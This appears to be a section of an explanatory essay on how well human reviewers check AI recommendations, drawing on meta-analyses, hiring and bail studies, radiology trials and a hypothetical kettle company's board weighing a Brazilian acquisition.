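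### From routine approvals to the boardroom

Most of this evidence comes from people who made many small, similar decisions. The kettle company's board will decide once whether to enter Brazil and can take weeks over it, so approval fatigue from fifty requests in a row is a poor guide to how the directors will behave. They also have less skill to lose, because none of them had much practice at entering new countries.

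The same difference may appear among Claude Code's users, who rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. People apparently look harder at a rare proposal about goals and methods than at one of many commands. Some users may have rejected plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, so the higher rate doesn't show that they found mistakes in the plans.

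Anchoring and framing probably carry over better to strategic decisions. A board that receives one finished plan for Brazil, with a sales forecast on the first page, has no daily experience of the market to check it against. Disagreeing can also be riskier for a director than for a purchasing manager, since she would be opposing months of work in front of the chief executive. Robodebt was itself a large policy decision that senior people had years to reconsider.

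Boards depended on reports from subordinates before AI, and some approved whatever management proposed. No study seems to have compared how directors review plans from AI and from people, so how much AI adds to this weakness is unknown.

Routine approvals can still affect a strategic decision through the assumptions behind it. A plan for Brazil might rest on 300 assumptions about import duties, shipping times and how many households own a kettle. If an AI system proposes them and an analyst approves them in an afternoon, she has well under two minutes for each. The directors may then debate the plan carefully for a month while it still relies on an incorrect figure that she approved.

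## When human review improves decisions

Reviewers often miss errors, but a company may still benefit from them if a person and an AI system together decide better than either would alone. Many experiments have tested this, and the results depend a good deal on whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with.

### Better than people, worse than the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

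g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of scores

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores for purchasing decisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, a manager with AI would score 6.4 points more than a manager alone, but 2.3 points less than the better of the manager or the AI alone. A company that compares assisted managers only with unassisted ones would not detect that 2.3-point shortfall.

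The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Drafting possible plans for Brazil is closer to the creative tasks, while choosing one of them is closer to the fixed-option tasks.

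Whether people or AI performed better alone made a larger difference. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. With AI, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% when classifying bird pictures. When identifying fake hotel reviews, it rose from 55% to 69%, which was still below the AI's 73%. A person made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, and the researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI.

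In one respect, the comparison understates the value of combining human and AI, because a company has to choose before it knows which is better. Suppose one would score 70 alone, the other 60, and both together 68. A company that can't tell which is better and picks one at random scores 65 on average, so it would do better to combine them. The kettle company is roughly in this position on Brazil, but not on cardboard boxes, where it can count the errors to find out which is better.

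Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern: people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two (−0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, selecting and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found similar patterns in almost entirely different studies, and in the venture tournament, adding the best investor's ranking also made the best model less accurate.

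The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Dividing the work is promising but not established, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways that explain the better results.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

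Most experiments last an hour or less, and the participants have little reason to know anything that the AI doesn't. Workplaces offer a fairer test of human review. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that adopted an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The companies had strong reason to care how long workers stayed, because they paid for weeks of training and half of the workers left within about 99 days.

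Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. To see whether overruling the test helped, the researchers looked at each hire and counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired. They then divided the total by the highest number possible. Suppose three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each passes over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made the maximum of six, three for each yellow, so her exception rate is a third.

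Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for about 6% less time.

Those managers may have had unusually weak green applicants that month, so the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over at first but started work in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4% and could be chance. Exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either, although output figures existed for only about a quarter of hires.

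The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow (lower-rated) applicant after every green (higher-rated) one had declined appears to have overruled the test. The study also compares managers who made many overrides with managers who made fewer, so it gives companies a reason to be suspicious of frequent overrides but doesn't show that the best number is zero.

### One judge in ten

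Bail decisions show that some people improve on an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether defendants would stay free until trial. The law let the judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases.

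A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. The researchers therefore compared a judge who released, say, 80% of defendants with the algorithm releasing the 80% it rated lowest-risk. To do this, they had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score.

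About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, in similar cases. They apparently differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

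### Private information and feedback

Private information doesn't by itself improve a reviewer's decisions, since the weaker judges also had it and it made their decisions worse. The purchasing manager at the kettle company might know that a supplier's best engineer has left, which may well affect deliveries, and that its sales director was rude to her at a trade fair, which probably won't. The company could require her to state which fact the system is missing and how it changes the expected result.

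People learn which facts are relevant only if they find out how their decisions turned out. The managers in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they hired. Bail judges can find out whether a released defendant is arrested again, but not how a detained one would have behaved. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers more about how their hires worked out, though they did not test this. Some judges' overreaction to a violent case suggests that people can learn the wrong lesson from a single vivid failure. Showing a manager the results of all her overrides together, next to the results of the recommendations she accepted, would probably be better.

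Even with good records, it is difficult for a company to identify its equivalent of the best judges so that only they can overrule AI. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge and still considered their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. They could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but couldn't be sure which ones did.

Both studies concern quick decisions about people the decision-maker hardly knew. Hoffman and colleagues expect private information to be more valuable in skilled work, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed things about the proposals' quality that the applicants' records did not show. A board that has spent months with a company it wants to buy may be more like those reviewers than the judges.

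### Measures that make reviewers think

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they missed some good advice. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Similarly, players in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues mostly kept their own drafts after the Coach had commented.

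Other designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published an experiment in 2021 in which 199 people used AI suggestions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it, and they followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately got a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy difficult thinking benefited more than others.

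A company that chooses an assistant based on which one its employees like could therefore make them less vigilant. Mitchell and colleagues cite related research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations, possibly because language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to check than the technical explanations of older systems. But the gain was measured against people working alone, and it may have come from following the AI more often when it was right, so it doesn't show that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes.

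The design of the whole assistant may matter more than any one feature. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo and colleagues (2026) built a strategy assistant called Aristotle, whose AI agents help the user state, test and revise a theory of how a plan would create value. They designed it as a "copilot" that supports the strategist instead of deciding for her. According to Csaszar and colleagues, using such a copilot or a general chatbot determined whether people evaluated the advice critically or passively delegated to it, which affected their confidence and how they revised their beliefs. Before offering a forecast for the Brazil decision, a copilot might ask the directors why earlier foreign kettles failed. But more critical users don't necessarily make better decisions, as the radiologists showed when they also rejected good advice.

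### Time and the freedom to refuse

A company can give reviewers more time for each decision by having them check fewer decisions. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the scans that the AI rated riskiest, and one radiologist read the rest. This cut the reading work by 44%, and radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per thousand women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 in the group screened normally. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so selection was not the only change. Its developers could also train it on a very large number of scans with known results, and nobody has comparable data for market entries.

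Shaw and Nave's results on puzzles give some indirect support for protected time, but people followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even without a time limit, so extra time alone is not enough. Zhu and colleagues recommend a veto period before an agent acts, but their experiment did not include one. The right length for a veto period probably depends on how long the reviewer needs to find a reason to object. For example, a two-day veto period on a supplier contract is of little use if it takes a week to get the supplier's accounts.

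Reviewers also need to be able to reject a recommendation without being penalised for it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a period when judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%, although judges were free to decide either way with or without a recommendation. Albright considers the results consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

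A written right to refuse may therefore do little if refusing remains the riskier choice. The kettle company could at least make the paperwork equal by having the purchasing manager write two sentences of reasons whether she accepts or rejects a contract. That would slow down every approval, and whether it would work is a guess.

Practising without AI is meant to preserve skills that reviewers would otherwise lose. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact despite little practice, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. The study did not test a programme for preserving these skills. If managers' skills fade in the same way, a purchasing manager should practise judging prices and suppliers rather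 than filling in forms. Practising on small contracts would be cheap. If she negotiates ten 20,000-dollar contracts a year herself and pays 1% more than the AI agent would have, the company pays an extra 2,000 dollars.

### A board considering an acquisition

Suppose the kettle company could enter Brazil by buying a small appliance maker there for 22 million dollars. An AI system values the business at 18 million and estimates that shared purchasing and shipping would add another 7 million, so it recommends the deal. The directors can't assume that their review will improve on this recommendation, since models have predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than people.

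The directors can't check all 300 assumptions in the plan, but they can look for the ones that could reverse the recommendation. The plan predicts a gain of 3 million dollars from the deal. If higher freight costs reduce that by 200,000 dollars, the deal still looks good. If the company achieves only half of the expected savings, the value falls by 3.5 million dollars and the deal loses half a million. The directors should therefore spend most of their time on the savings, and ask someone who did not prepare the plan to estimate them separately.

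To find out later whether their review was worth anything, the directors have to start keeping records before they see the AI's recommendation.

| When | What to record | What it could show | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's view | Each director's highest price, main reason and estimated chances of several outcomes | Whether AI changed their minds | Radiologists and lay people, not directors |
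| Before discussion | The AI's first answer, with the model version, instructions and documents it used | Whether the board improved on it | Experiments that also tested AI alone, mostly on short tasks |
| During the review | Every change to the plan, the fact behind it and whether the AI had that fact | Whether changes rest on relevant private information | Bail judges |
| During the review | Hours spent, objections raised and what happened to them | Whether anyone had time and freedom to disagree | Timed puzzles and bail judges |
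| One to five years later | The result of every forecast, and what became of companies the board declined to buy | Whether the changes helped | Hiring managers, with feedback only suggested as a remedy |

None of that evidence comes from boards, so every step in the table is an extrapolation. The forecasts should concern things that the directors can check within a year or two, such as whether the Brazilian company keeps its five largest retailers. They can then score each forecast as

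error = (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a director first puts the chance of keeping the retailers at 60%, sees that the AI says 90% and moves to 80%. If a retailer leaves, her error has risen from 0.36 to 0.64, so the AI made her forecast worse. It is still lower than the AI's own error of 0.81, so she improved on the AI. If all five stay, her error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.04, but the AI alone would have had an error of only 0.01.

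A dozen such forecasts about one acquisition are weak evidence, because a recession in Brazil could make most of them wrong at once. A company that buys several businesses a year could pool the results across them. The kettle company will learn more about whether the review changed anything than about whether the changes were good. Tracking the companies it declined to buy would partly correct the same lopsided feedback that bail judges get, though another owner may run those companies differently.

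Some directors will object to the records because shareholders who sue over a failed acquisition might use a director's written doubts against her. Lawyers may also advise her to write as little as possible. A full review takes weeks, and a rival bidder may not wait. If the seller wants an answer in two days, the directors can still spend half an hour writing down their own prices and forecasts before they open the AI's report, and start their review with the estimate of savings.

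A board could test how well its directors catch errors without waiting years for the results of their decisions. Someone could change one important figure in the file on an old acquisition and have each director review it alone. In a similar test, Anthropic's testers encountered a planted dangerous command. If two of eight directors find the error, the board has a rough estimate of how much it catches. That estimate may be too high, because directors who know it is a drill will probably read more carefully than they would before a real vote.
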